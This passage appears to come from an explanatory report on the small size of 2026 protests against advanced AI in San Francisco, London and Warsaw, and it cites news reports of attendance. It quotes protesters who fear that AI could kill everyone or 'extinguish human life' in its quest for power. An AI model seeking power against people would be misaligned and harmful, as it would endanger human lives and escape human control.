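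The rallies were small. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 14 November to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). The organiser told the crowd that companies might soon develop an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone there, including him. His movement had announced rallies in about 20 cities. Even if each had drawn as many people as the one in San Francisco, the total would have been about 3,000.

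Two marches in London allow a rough comparison over time. More than 300 people marched there in February 2026 to demand a pause in AI development, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. In November, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gave the attendance at another march only as "hundreds". If the events of the summer and September had started a mass movement, attendance would probably have shown a clearer increase.

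The prediction has been fairly accurate for the general public so far, though two or three months is a short time to build a movement. It is also unclear whether a different subject would have drawn more protesters. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes a September protest in Warsaw where the slogans included "protect jobs" and the demonstrators were about 30 robots.

The London march shows that the message can move people who find it hard to believe. One marcher, a 33-year-old named Chris, told a reporter that AI could "extinguish human life" in its quest for power. He admitted twice that this sounded like science fiction, but he still came to the march.
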